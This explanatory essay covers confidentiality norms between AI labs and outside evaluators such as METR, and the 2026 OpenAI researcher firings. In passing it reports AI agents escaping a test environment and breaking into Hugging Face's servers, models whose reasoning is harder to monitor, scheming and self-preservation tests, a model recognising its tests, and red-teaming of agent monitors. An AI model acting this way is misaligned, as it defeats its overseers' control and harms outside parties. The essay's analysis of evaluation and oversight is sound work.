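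OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests designed to provoke made-up answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models refused less often and got more wrong. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Anthropic looked for other problems, including sycophancy, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts by a model to preserve itself, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

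These scores are a poor guide to which lab's models were safer. In one test, for example, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that human testers had developed by attacking OpenAI's own models, so the prompts may have missed Claude's weak points. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and warned against drawing sweeping conclusions.

The exercise was more useful as a check on each lab's own judgement. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed the problems it was already working on, but also covered situations it had given less attention, such as a model deciding to report wrongdoing. It found the tests fairly easy to run and thought common tools would make another round easier. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so the results covered models that OpenAI was already replacing.

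In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to agreeing on another round of testing. A Chinese news summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes a legally binding contract that the companies and their lawyers had discussed earlier in the year. Under it, each lab would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

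The companies then dropped the plan, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), a column for investors that relies on other people's reporting. The reasons are unknown, but Ehsan suggests that the lawyers may have worried about liability. If a lab releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing about a flaw, anyone the model harms can use the warning in court. He also mentions distillation (training one model on another's answers), since a tester collects many of a model's answers. Either worry could have mattered, but neither company has confirmed it. Fear of exposing unreleased models is a less likely explanation, because the contract would have excluded them.

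The failure is discouraging because the terms were about as easy to meet as those of 2025. The two labs had done something very similar once before and publicly praised it.

### What a shared office lacks

A hub has a neutral host, as the chipmakers did in SEMATECH, which sold no chips. A lab can therefore send people to a hub without helping a competitor run it. A neutral host was probably necessary in Austin, since Motorola's engineers seem unlikely to have shared their best ideas at an Intel plant. But the host had little to do with what members agreed to share, because they refused to share their processes in the same building where they later worked together on machines.

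The narrower subject seems to have mattered more. SEMATECH made progress with equipment, the SNP Consortium dealt only with genetic markers, and the Frontier Model Forum's members picked three categories. A hub covers AI safety in general, and people there can talk about anything, which helps someone who doesn't yet know what to ask. But it also means nobody has worked out beforehand which parts of a subject are safe to discuss. The chipmakers had to do that before their engineers could be useful to each other.

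All of these arrangements also had written rules on results, but the rules differed widely. SEMATECH gave its members early access, the drug companies published everything, and INPO kept its reports confidential. A SEMATECH engineer could know before she spoke who would be able to use what she said. The Berkeley and London hubs publish no such rule, so a researcher there has to guess, and her employer's lawyers will probably advise her to say nothing.

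Members' contributions were rarely exactly equal. The ten drug companies paid about the same, but SEMATECH's fee depended on sales, with a minimum and a maximum. It was important that every member paid something. Irwin and Klenow point out that firms that share research to avoid duplicating it need to set a minimum contribution, because otherwise each firm would leave the others to pay. Some hubs charge for a desk, but they don't require anyone to share findings. A researcher can listen at every lunch without saying anything useful, unless people notice and stop talking to her. The Frontier Model Forum may have the same weakness, since its agreement is voluntary and it hasn't published any minimum that members must share.

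Compulsory contributions would be awkward in a hub, partly because the people there don't all have similar knowledge to share. SEMATECH's members were all chipmakers, and each had manufacturing experience that the others could use. A nonprofit evaluator has no frontier model, so she has no comparable secrets to offer the labs. They talk to her because they want her tests and judgement, and she may hear from several of them in the same month.

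## How does an evaluator keep several labs' secrets apart?

METR, an evaluator in this position, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial assessments of their models' risks. A researcher who tests one company's unreleased model learns roughly how good it is and can guess when customers will get it. The other four companies would like to know both, and she may have lunch with their staff the same day.

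### Six levels and a panda

In February 2026, METR published an outline of how it protects confidential information, with short excerpts from its internal policy. It sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", which most of its staff can't see. The levels apply to information about the models it tests, its relationships with labs, its policy work and its funding. METR hasn't published the names of the levels in between.

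Staff use the secrecy level as a prefix in Slack and on documents, so nobody has to remember how secret something is. The software also stops anyone from sharing a document outside METR unless they explicitly mark it for that purpose, and METR centrally controls who belongs to each Slack channel.

When a lab gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean, and they normally call the company "playful-panda lab", so they don't have to change how they talk when someone else sits down. Only the researchers on that evaluation can run the model or read its output. They also work in a secret copy of METR's code, presumably because their changes could reveal something about the model.

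METR gives staff standard answers to sensitive questions. New employees practise them in one-to-one training, where a colleague questions them in realistic settings. METR also logs and reviews slips and near misses, and praises people who handle confidential information carefully.

### Who may know the date of a test

Suppose the lab from the hypothetical lunch has arranged for METR to test its new model in the last week of February. Outside tests often come shortly before a release, so a rival who learned the date could guess that the model was due in March.

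METR puts evaluation timelines at its most restricted level, along with the model's capabilities and the name of its developer. METR researchers who aren't running the test shouldn't know its date, though they may notice that some of their colleagues are suddenly busy. METR also warns staff that the displays outside its meeting rooms show the names of calendar events. Calling an event "Panda meeting" is much safer than using the lab's name, but a passer-by who had read METR's post could still work out that METR was testing something unreleased.

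Suppose a METR colleague who isn't on the evaluation asks the evaluator at lunch what she is doing next week. She could say, "I don't discuss which models we're testing." METR hasn't published its standard answers, but this one would fit its rules. She should give the same answer to an employee of the lab that made the model, since many people at a large company don't know when its next model will go to outside testers. If her colleague guesses the wrong lab, she shouldn't correct him.

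After the lab releases the model, it may announce that METR tested it. The exact date of the test could still stay confidential, because it would show how long the lab had to fix whatever METR found.

In August, METR (2026) described a simpler system of four categories for the data it gets from companies. It put the output of private models in the third category, and release dates, training processes and internal incidents in the fourth, which is the most sensitive. METR therefore treats the March date as more sensitive than a transcript of the model misbehaving. Competition law also makes the date riskier to share than the transcript.

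### Opinions, thin walls and money

METR also tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on labs. They can say that a lab's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or compare results METR has published. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping claims such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". Even if a METR researcher based such a claim entirely on public information, people who know that she sees unreleased models would take it as a hint. METR's staff are among the few outsiders who could correct an exaggerated rumour about a lab's lead, and the rule can stop them from doing so.

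METR's examples of easy slips include poor soundproofing and betting on public prediction markets about subjects staff may have inside knowledge of. A bet can move the market price, which anyone can see. The published excerpts contain no separate rules for shared buildings or social events, although room displays and thin walls matter most where people from other organisations walk past. The single-person call booths at FAR Labs would help with phone calls but not with evaluation team meetings.

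Money can give people a reason to misuse what they know. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, but it does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. By contrast, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo Research, one of the London hub's first tenants, generally asks labs to pay the market rate. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a lab off that lab's evaluation. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in which Anthropic announced that a METR team would get employee-like access, also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess.

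### Conjecture's secrets

Conjecture, an AI company in London, published a secrecy policy in 2022 because it worried that its own safety research might produce discoveries that would speed up the development of human-level AI. It called these discoveries "infohazards", a narrower use of Bostrom's idea. The policy even covered Conjecture's interest in a published method for training networks faster, because news of that interest might draw attention to the method.

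Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels of secrecy. Each secret project had a written list of everyone who knew about it. Private projects were open to a loosely defined group, such as Conjecture and Redwood Research, and public ones were open to anybody. The company advised staff to use the private level sparingly because its boundaries were vague. But much of what people say in a hub would fall into that level, since they mean it for the field and not for the public.

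Conjecture restricted secrets within its own staff because a leak becomes more likely as more people know them. If each of 30 people independently has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the probability that all 30 do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. With only five people at 95% each, it is 77%, so telling five people instead of 30 helps about as much as raising each person's reliability from 95% to 99%. METR's limit on who can see an evaluation reduces the risk in the same way.

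Conjecture asked staff to sign NDAs, and the penalty for deliberately leaking a secret was dismissal. Between organisations, it relied mainly on the threat that "your reputation is forever tarnished", which it thought was enough in such a small field. But reputation protects a secret only if people can trace the leak. If six people hear something at lunch and a rival lab knows it a week later, all six can plausibly deny having passed it on. The field has also grown since 2022, so a person who loses the trust of one group can more easily find another. Labs have a stronger hold over METR because they can cut off its access to their models.

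Conjecture's advice on social events was more detailed than anything METR has published. In one scenario, an employee is having coffee with other researchers when someone mentions an exciting idea related to the employee's secret project. Conjecture told the employee not to discuss it, even if the two might never meet again, but to "feel free" to find out how far the other person had got. This protects the secret but disadvantages the person who spoke openly. If both people followed this policy, neither would say anything useful.

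In another scenario, an employee realises after a conversation that he has said too much. He was supposed to tell the project leader and the company's "infohazard coordinator" before going back to the people who heard him. This was probably wise, since listeners who are asked to forget a remark learn it was important.

### Labels from computer security

Computer security teams use the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), to show how widely information may be shared. It defines four labels and a stricter version of one of them. The person who provides the information chooses the label, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to ask that person.

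| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

If her employer agreed, the researcher in the lunch example could share how her model behaved under test, label that information GREEN, and leave out everything else. The evaluator and the rival could then tell colleagues in AI safety but couldn't post about it publicly. She would have to say which community she meant, because FIRST assumes the computer security field when none is named.

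AMBER would be a poor choice for a lab sharing information with an evaluator. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the American government's cybersecurity agency, explains that if a client passes information to its security provider as AMBER, the provider can share it with its other clients, who can share it with theirs. The information can soon spread as widely as if it were labelled GREEN. METR is in a similar position to that provider. FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services, so it is debatable whether the labs METR tests would count, but a careful lab would choose AMBER+STRICT or RED.

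According to CISA, someone who holds AMBER+STRICT information may use it to protect other organisations without sharing it with them. An evaluator who learned from one lab that its model recognised her tests could likewise improve the tests she gives every lab without explaining why. The other labs would get much of the safety benefit, though one that saw the new questions might guess what had prompted them.

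The Traffic Light Protocol works less well in conversation. CISA tells people to treat unlabelled remarks as CLEAR, meaning they can be shared freely, but the same remarks are confidential under a lab's NDA. An event's organisers can set a different default, and a hub presumably could too. The labels aren't legally binding, so even a correct label wouldn't protect a researcher whose contract forbids her to speak.

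The Chatham House Rule dates from 1927, according to *Chatham House Rule*, a guide from the American research institute RFF. It hides only who spoke and who else was there, so it would not protect the date of METR's test, which a rival could use without knowing who mentioned it. Chatham House, the London think tank that created the Rule, sometimes holds meetings off the record when the Rule isn't strict enough.

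People can combine the two systems. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre CIRCL, has a tag that adds the Chatham House Rule to an AMBER label, for example when the person who reported a vulnerability doesn't want to be named. A lab could use the same combination to warn others about a flaw without admitting that its own model has it.

### What silence gives away

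METR warns staff that they can reveal information just by confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model. Suppose METR is testing a lab's unreleased model in 30 weeks out of 100, and a rival's researcher asks an evaluator about it every week. If the evaluator truthfully says "no" in the other 70 weeks and declines to answer in the 30, every refusal means "yes". If she says "no" in only 35 of the 70 weeks, she refuses 65 times, and 30 of those refusals mean "yes". A refusal then raises the researcher's estimate of the chance that METR is testing the model from 30% to 46%. He learns nothing from a refusal only if she refuses every time.

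In the 1970s, the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to raise part of a Soviet submarine. American lawyers still call such a refusal a Glomar response. It works only if people also use it when they have nothing to hide, which is hard to keep up among friends because an honest "no" seems harmless and a refusal seems rude.

Conjecture gave its staff mixed advice about whether to acknowledge secrets. They were supposed to admit, if asked directly, that they followed a policy of keeping some things secret. But the company also told them it was usually safer to talk about other work and avoid implying that such secrets existed. Its most useful suggestion was that employees could mention that Conjecture had secret projects even if they weren't part of any. If everyone says this, the answer doesn't reveal who knows something.

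Published reports raise the same problem. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, who works at METR, answered a reader's question with a denial and a list of what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. This was helpful, but readers may draw their own conclusions if METR can't give the same assurance about a later report.

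METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR found some of them hard even to describe clearly without revealing what they covered. Competitors therefore learned that Anthropic had something they might want to copy, but not what it was.

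### Slower research and unseen mistakes

Separation inside an evaluator also makes its work harder. Suppose one METR team finds that a model hides its mistakes in an unusual way, and another team sees the same thing in a rival's model. Their combined findings would be evidence of a general problem, but under METR's rules neither team can see the other's transcripts. Conjecture acknowledged this drawback in its policy, noting that researchers benefit a lot from asking many people about a project. It gave its coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, access to every secret and private project, so at least one person could notice such a connection. METR's outline doesn't mention a similar coordinator.

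An evaluator could instead assign the same researcher to both models. She would notice the pattern, but she would also know two competitors' secrets, and no access control can separate them in her memory. METR's published rules don't prevent her from testing rival labs' models one after the other.

Keeping secrets can also be lonely. Conjecture said most of its employees socialised mainly with colleagues and talked a lot about their projects. It warned that people who felt stressed or isolated were more likely to leak, and considered letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret project. It also wanted people to be able to keep a secret without any social penalty. A written policy can help, because "I'm not allowed to discuss that" sounds less personal than "I don't want to tell you".

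Outsiders have little way to check whether any of these rules work. METR doesn't publish its log of slips, so nobody else knows how often its staff reveal too much in casual conversation. It has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor assessed whether its security controls were well designed at a particular time. A Type II audit also tests whether the controls work over a longer period, but neither audit would detect a careless remark.

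Two security incidents in 2026 give some evidence about METR's computer systems. In the March incident, attackers stole an access key from a researcher's personal cloud server and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000 that the model's developer had given METR for free. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and the key worked only on public models, so METR's internal barriers limited the damage.

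They worked less well in May, when METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases from the internet. The database wasn't supposed to hold sensitive data, but someone had mistakenly included some from restricted models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. Attackers had briefly probed the same system, but METR found no sign that they had read anything private. METR described both incidents publicly, after showing the post to several of the AI companies it works with and making minor wording changes. Its contracts probably didn't require that much openness, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's own account.

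Confidentiality also makes an evaluator's conclusions harder to trust. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was all under NDA, with no right to share its findings outside the labs. METR can now publish far more, but readers may still have to accept a conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote in a personal capacity while working at METR, argued that the field can't develop safety standards through opaque judgement. An accountant can keep a client's records private and still give a useful opinion, because other accountants know what the checks involve. AI evaluators have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence to judge whether an evaluator has interpreted it correctly.

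## What happened when OpenAI and three of its researchers disagreed about the norms?

METR coaches its staff on what they may say to outsiders. Lab employees who deal with METR also need to know what they may say, and in October 2026 OpenAI and three of its safety researchers publicly disagreed about this. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The three say they followed the company's rules and customs at the time. Neither side has published the policies or messages that could show who is right.

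The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) dates the dismissals to the same day.

### Why rival labs were discussing model designs

All three had worked on the "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A person or a second model reading it may catch the first model planning to cheat. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni, Wang and dozens of co-authors published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper that supported this kind of monitoring but warned that it was imperfect and might not last. The co-authors came from competing labs, evaluators and UK AISI, and included Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Erik Jenner of Google DeepMind and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

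Monitoring works only if a model reasons in words that people can follow and that reflect what it is doing. A lab that penalises a model for writing down bad plans may teach it to leave them out. A new design could also let a model do most of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. If that design performs better, a lab that rejects it on safety grounds may lose customers to one that adopts it. The labs therefore have a reason to make joint commitments, which Balesni was working on when OpenAI fired him.

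But labs can hardly agree to avoid a design without describing it. A warning that the design hides a model's reasoning is a safety finding. If a rival also learns that a competitor has made the design work, that is a hint about capabilities, and the rival may decide to copy the design.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have raised this problem. On 1 September, The Information reported concerns about how well people could monitor the model. Free Press Journal describes a design that reportedly improves performance but makes the reasoning less visible. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) that strongly criticises OpenAI, says the company has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor. So OpenAI was willing to publish the safety finding but had good commercial reasons to keep the design secret.

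### Korbak and the investigators

Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI, where he helped investigate why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR during an outside investigation OpenAI had requested. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

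Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). He said he learned in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

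According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how he had talked to METR. Even with full authority to speak to METR, he could have told it too much or used the wrong channel, though he may have done neither. The role was awkward in any case, because an investigator wants as much information as possible and the company wants to limit what it shares. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that METR and Redwood Research had six days inside OpenAI, and that critics thought METR got too little time and access. An employee who answers questions generously to make up for that may help the investigation but alarm his own security department.

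### Balesni and the other labs

Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, but his account mainly concerns the commitments on monitorability. He and his two colleagues defended this work in a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Balesni discussed it with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

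Koch quotes Balesni as saying OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

If his account is accurate, he took more care than most people do before a conversation in a hub. But removing sensitive details works only if the person removing them can tell which details matter. An expert on model design may learn a good deal from a sentence that looks harmless to a safety researcher, especially if the expert has read a news story about the same model. Executives can also support a project without approving everything someone says while working on it. The letter describes an "understanding" that senior people were supportive, which may have meant explicit permission or only general encouragement.

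### Wang and the executive's inbox

Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019 and later led a team at UK AISI before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She says the reason OpenAI gave her was about access to an executive's email, so by her account the company did not accuse her of telling outsiders anything.

OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. According to the letter, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

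OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or disputed these details. If they are complete, she did roughly what METR asks its own staff to do after a slip. A company that fires people who report their own accidents will probably hear about fewer accidents. But OpenAI may have had other evidence against her, and her account alone can't rule that out.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has given the same general reason for the firings throughout, but few details. In its first statement, quoted in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), the company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told the Journal that they had broken policies on "accessing and handling" such information. "Accessing" may refer to Wang's case and "handling" to the other two, but OpenAI hasn't explained the wording.

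On 9 October, the day after the letter, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three that included several violations. It did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

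That last point is in tension with Korbak's account but doesn't strictly contradict it. OpenAI declined to give METR as a reason in public, which is different from denying that anyone mentioned METR to Korbak in private. A pattern could also include several small violations, none of which would have been enough on its own to get someone fired.

A Journal investigation published on 22 October gave more detail. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher and another co-author of the 2025 paper. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the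 only reason for the firings.

Free Press Journal's summary adds that the company suspected the three of passing details of its internal model designs to Greenblatt. The investigation reportedly began after The Information's article on Astra, which OpenAI treated as a possible leak. Bloomberg had earlier reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which might not mean model design. In their letter, the three deny being The Information's source and point out that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

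OpenAI would have had good reason to act if someone had passed on an unreleased design. A competitor could have used it, and copying it might also have spread the loss of monitorability that the researchers were trying to prevent. Disappearing messages would have made it hard for the company to find out what the person had shared. But many security-conscious people turn them on by default because they limit the damage if someone steals a phone. An employee who uses them for work also loses messages that might clear her of suspicion.

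The three had also criticised the industry in public that September. Balesni wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, and Wang warned against racing towards AI that improves itself. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Tech Times UK found no reporting that tied these posts to the dismissals. OpenAI kept all three employed for about three weeks after Balesni's and Korbak's posts, which fits its claim that speaking out wasn't the reason. But the delay is weak evidence, because OpenAI's investigation was under way that month.

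### What the letter says about the rules

In the letter, the three researchers' main complaint about working norms is that people inside OpenAI could no longer tell what they were allowed to do. They argue that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". They write that Korbak tried to follow the policies that existed at each stage. If conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, they argue, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

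The three researchers had an obvious motive to call the rules unclear, since they were accused of breaking them. But they sent this claim to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, and inventing it would have been risky because some of those readers presumably knew how the investigation had gone. OpenAI had just as much motive to call its policies "clear", and outsiders can't check whether they are because the company hasn't published them.

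The researchers make three recommendations in their letter. First, OpenAI should keep its public commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the firings as a pretext to drop METR or restrict auditors' access. Sam Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September. Second, OpenAI and other labs should stop making changes that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. Third, OpenAI should reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. The researchers also ask for the letter to circulate widely among staff.

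OpenAI answered with its statement of 9 October and, according to Forlini, an internal memo. EconoTimes reported on 23 October that OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which suggests that it had not abandoned outside assessment. It doesn't appear to have published the rule for employees that the letter requested. A contract with an assessor can settle what the assessor may see, but it may not help a researcher work out whether she can answer a text from a friend at another organisation.

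### How a clear policy can still leave people guessing

Suppose a lab's written policy says that staff may discuss sensitive work with outsiders only through approved software and with a manager's consent. For a year, its researchers swap ideas with outsiders on their own phones. Their managers know and are pleased with the results, and new employees learn the practice by watching colleagues. Then the lab suspects a leak and enforces the policy as written. The lab's claim that the policy was clear and the researchers' claim that they did what everyone did would both be true.

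Whether OpenAI worked this way is unknown, but the example shows why "clear policies" and "norms as they stood at the time" could both be honest descriptions. An arrangement like this suits an employer while nothing goes wrong, because the lab benefits from open exchange without having to approve any particular disclosure. If there is trouble, the employee takes most of the blame.

The aerospace engineers von Hippel described also relied on custom, but they knew when to stop sharing because everyone could see an important contract coming. If Astra's design made secrecy much more valuable to OpenAI in the summer of 2026, people working on safety may have had no comparable signal. Some of them had been asked to talk to outsiders more than before, because of the Hugging Face investigation.

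OpenAI had an earlier, similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* discusses, he added that staff often asked outsiders for feedback on safety ideas at the time. He also said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing the document. OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about the company.

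Aschenbrenner's dismissal weakens the suggestion that the danger was new in October 2026, because anyone at OpenAI who remembered it knew that sharing an edited document with outsiders could get them fired. OpenAI also seems to have had two years to explain to its staff how to share such documents safely. If it did so in internal documents, publishing the relevant passages would strengthen its case considerably, and it could probably do that without revealing anything about its models.

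Outsiders can't tell from the dispute whether the three caused any harm, or whether OpenAI used a real violation as an excuse to remove people it found troublesome. To judge that, they would need the dated policies, the surviving messages, and a record of what Balesni's managers and Korbak's superiors had approved. OpenAI can't easily publish messages that it says contain secrets, and the researchers presumably can't either without breaking their contracts. A neutral person with access to all of it could report a conclusion without revealing the details, but neither side has announced such a review.

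The dispute is also only indirect evidence about shared workspaces, because the disputed exchanges seem to have taken place through phone messages and official projects rather than conversation in a hub. People in a hub would find it even harder to reconstruct what they had permission to say, since spoken remarks leave less of a record than messages.

### Effects on other staff and labs

The three researchers wrote that the firings, and the way OpenAI communicated about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang went further, saying the message to remaining employees was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Forlini reported continuing debate inside the company. That is some evidence of unease, but the fullest descriptions of the fear come from the three who had just lost their jobs. There is no public survey of OpenAI's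 staff, and no count of people who have withdrawn from outside work.

Fear of this kind could plausibly stop conversations that the employer would have welcomed. Suppose a researcher thinks losing her job would be as bad as missing 500 useful conversations with outsiders. If she believes one conversation in 10,000 will get her fired, the expected loss from each is equivalent to missing 0.05 of a useful conversation, so she keeps talking. If the dismissals lead her to raise that estimate to one in 250, the expected loss rises to two useful conversations, so she stops. She has to apply the higher estimate to every conversation unless a clear rule lets her limit it to the ones that are forbidden.

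The reported phone searches may also affect outsiders. Someone who advises several labs may have sent one lab's employee messages that mention another lab's work. If the employee's lab has its security staff read those messages, they may learn a competitor's secrets while looking for their own. There is no report that this happened at OpenAI, but evaluators now have a reason to keep labs' information out of personal messages with lab staff.

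Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, and he promised to demand more transparency. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI noted that whistleblower law doesn't protect disclosures to private safety groups, but he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the three. Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was punishing unapproved sharing just as the industry was starting to invite outside evaluators in.

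No other lab appears to have changed its rules in response. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators such as METR check its safety practices, but it announced this before the firings. The effect on the cross-company monitorability work is unknown, although OpenAI has lost the person who was leading its part in it. The Jussieu results suggest that any wider damage would be slow to show up in joint papers. Informal warnings between labs could drop much sooner, but hardly anyone outside the labs would notice.

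## What terms govern outside assessors who work inside a lab?

The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations, and some of the terms are public. An embedded assessor has a written agreement about what she may see, whom she may talk to and what she may repeat, which people in a hub lack. She can see far more than anyone would learn over lunch in Berkeley, but OpenAI has a say in much of what she tells the public.

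### The first visits

In March 2026, METR sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to examine part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks largely on their own. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls this the first embedded assessment at a frontier lab. The METR employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR thought one of them would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good reason to let assessors work inside a lab.

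OpenAI let outsiders in that summer, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators were two METR employees, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for Redwood Research. (Greenblatt's Signal chats with OpenAI employees reportedly came up later in the company's leak investigation, so OpenAI had itself authorised some of his contact with its staff that summer.)

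The three assessors spent six days at OpenAI. They could ask how the company had put together the data it gave them, and they asked for a fuller set of transcripts when the first one had gaps. But they couldn't run the model involved or look directly at the data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They had far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

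That summer, METR and Redwood each had an employee at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine the company's monitoring of its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two employees could read OpenAI's internal code, documentation and monitoring settings, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and METR published an account of the exercise ten weeks after it ended. A lab is probably more willing to give broad access when its own security team will read the results first.

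### What Amodei and Altman promised

After these visits, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to checking that labs follow the safety practices they describe in public. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too.

Neither phrase has an exact meaning. Employees can usually ask colleagues in other teams for help, search old messages and sit in on a meeting that turns out to be relevant, but no large company lets every employee see everything. Charnock and colleagues suggest a more usable definition, which gives an assessor the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers.

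OpenAI soon began to add conditions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and wanted time to fix problems before anyone made those problems public. A week later, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for "employee-equivalent access". Apollo argued that testing only the finished model is too late, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face arise much earlier in development and depend partly on a company's procedures.

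OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. Apollo now described a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, with "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* stated more bluntly that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

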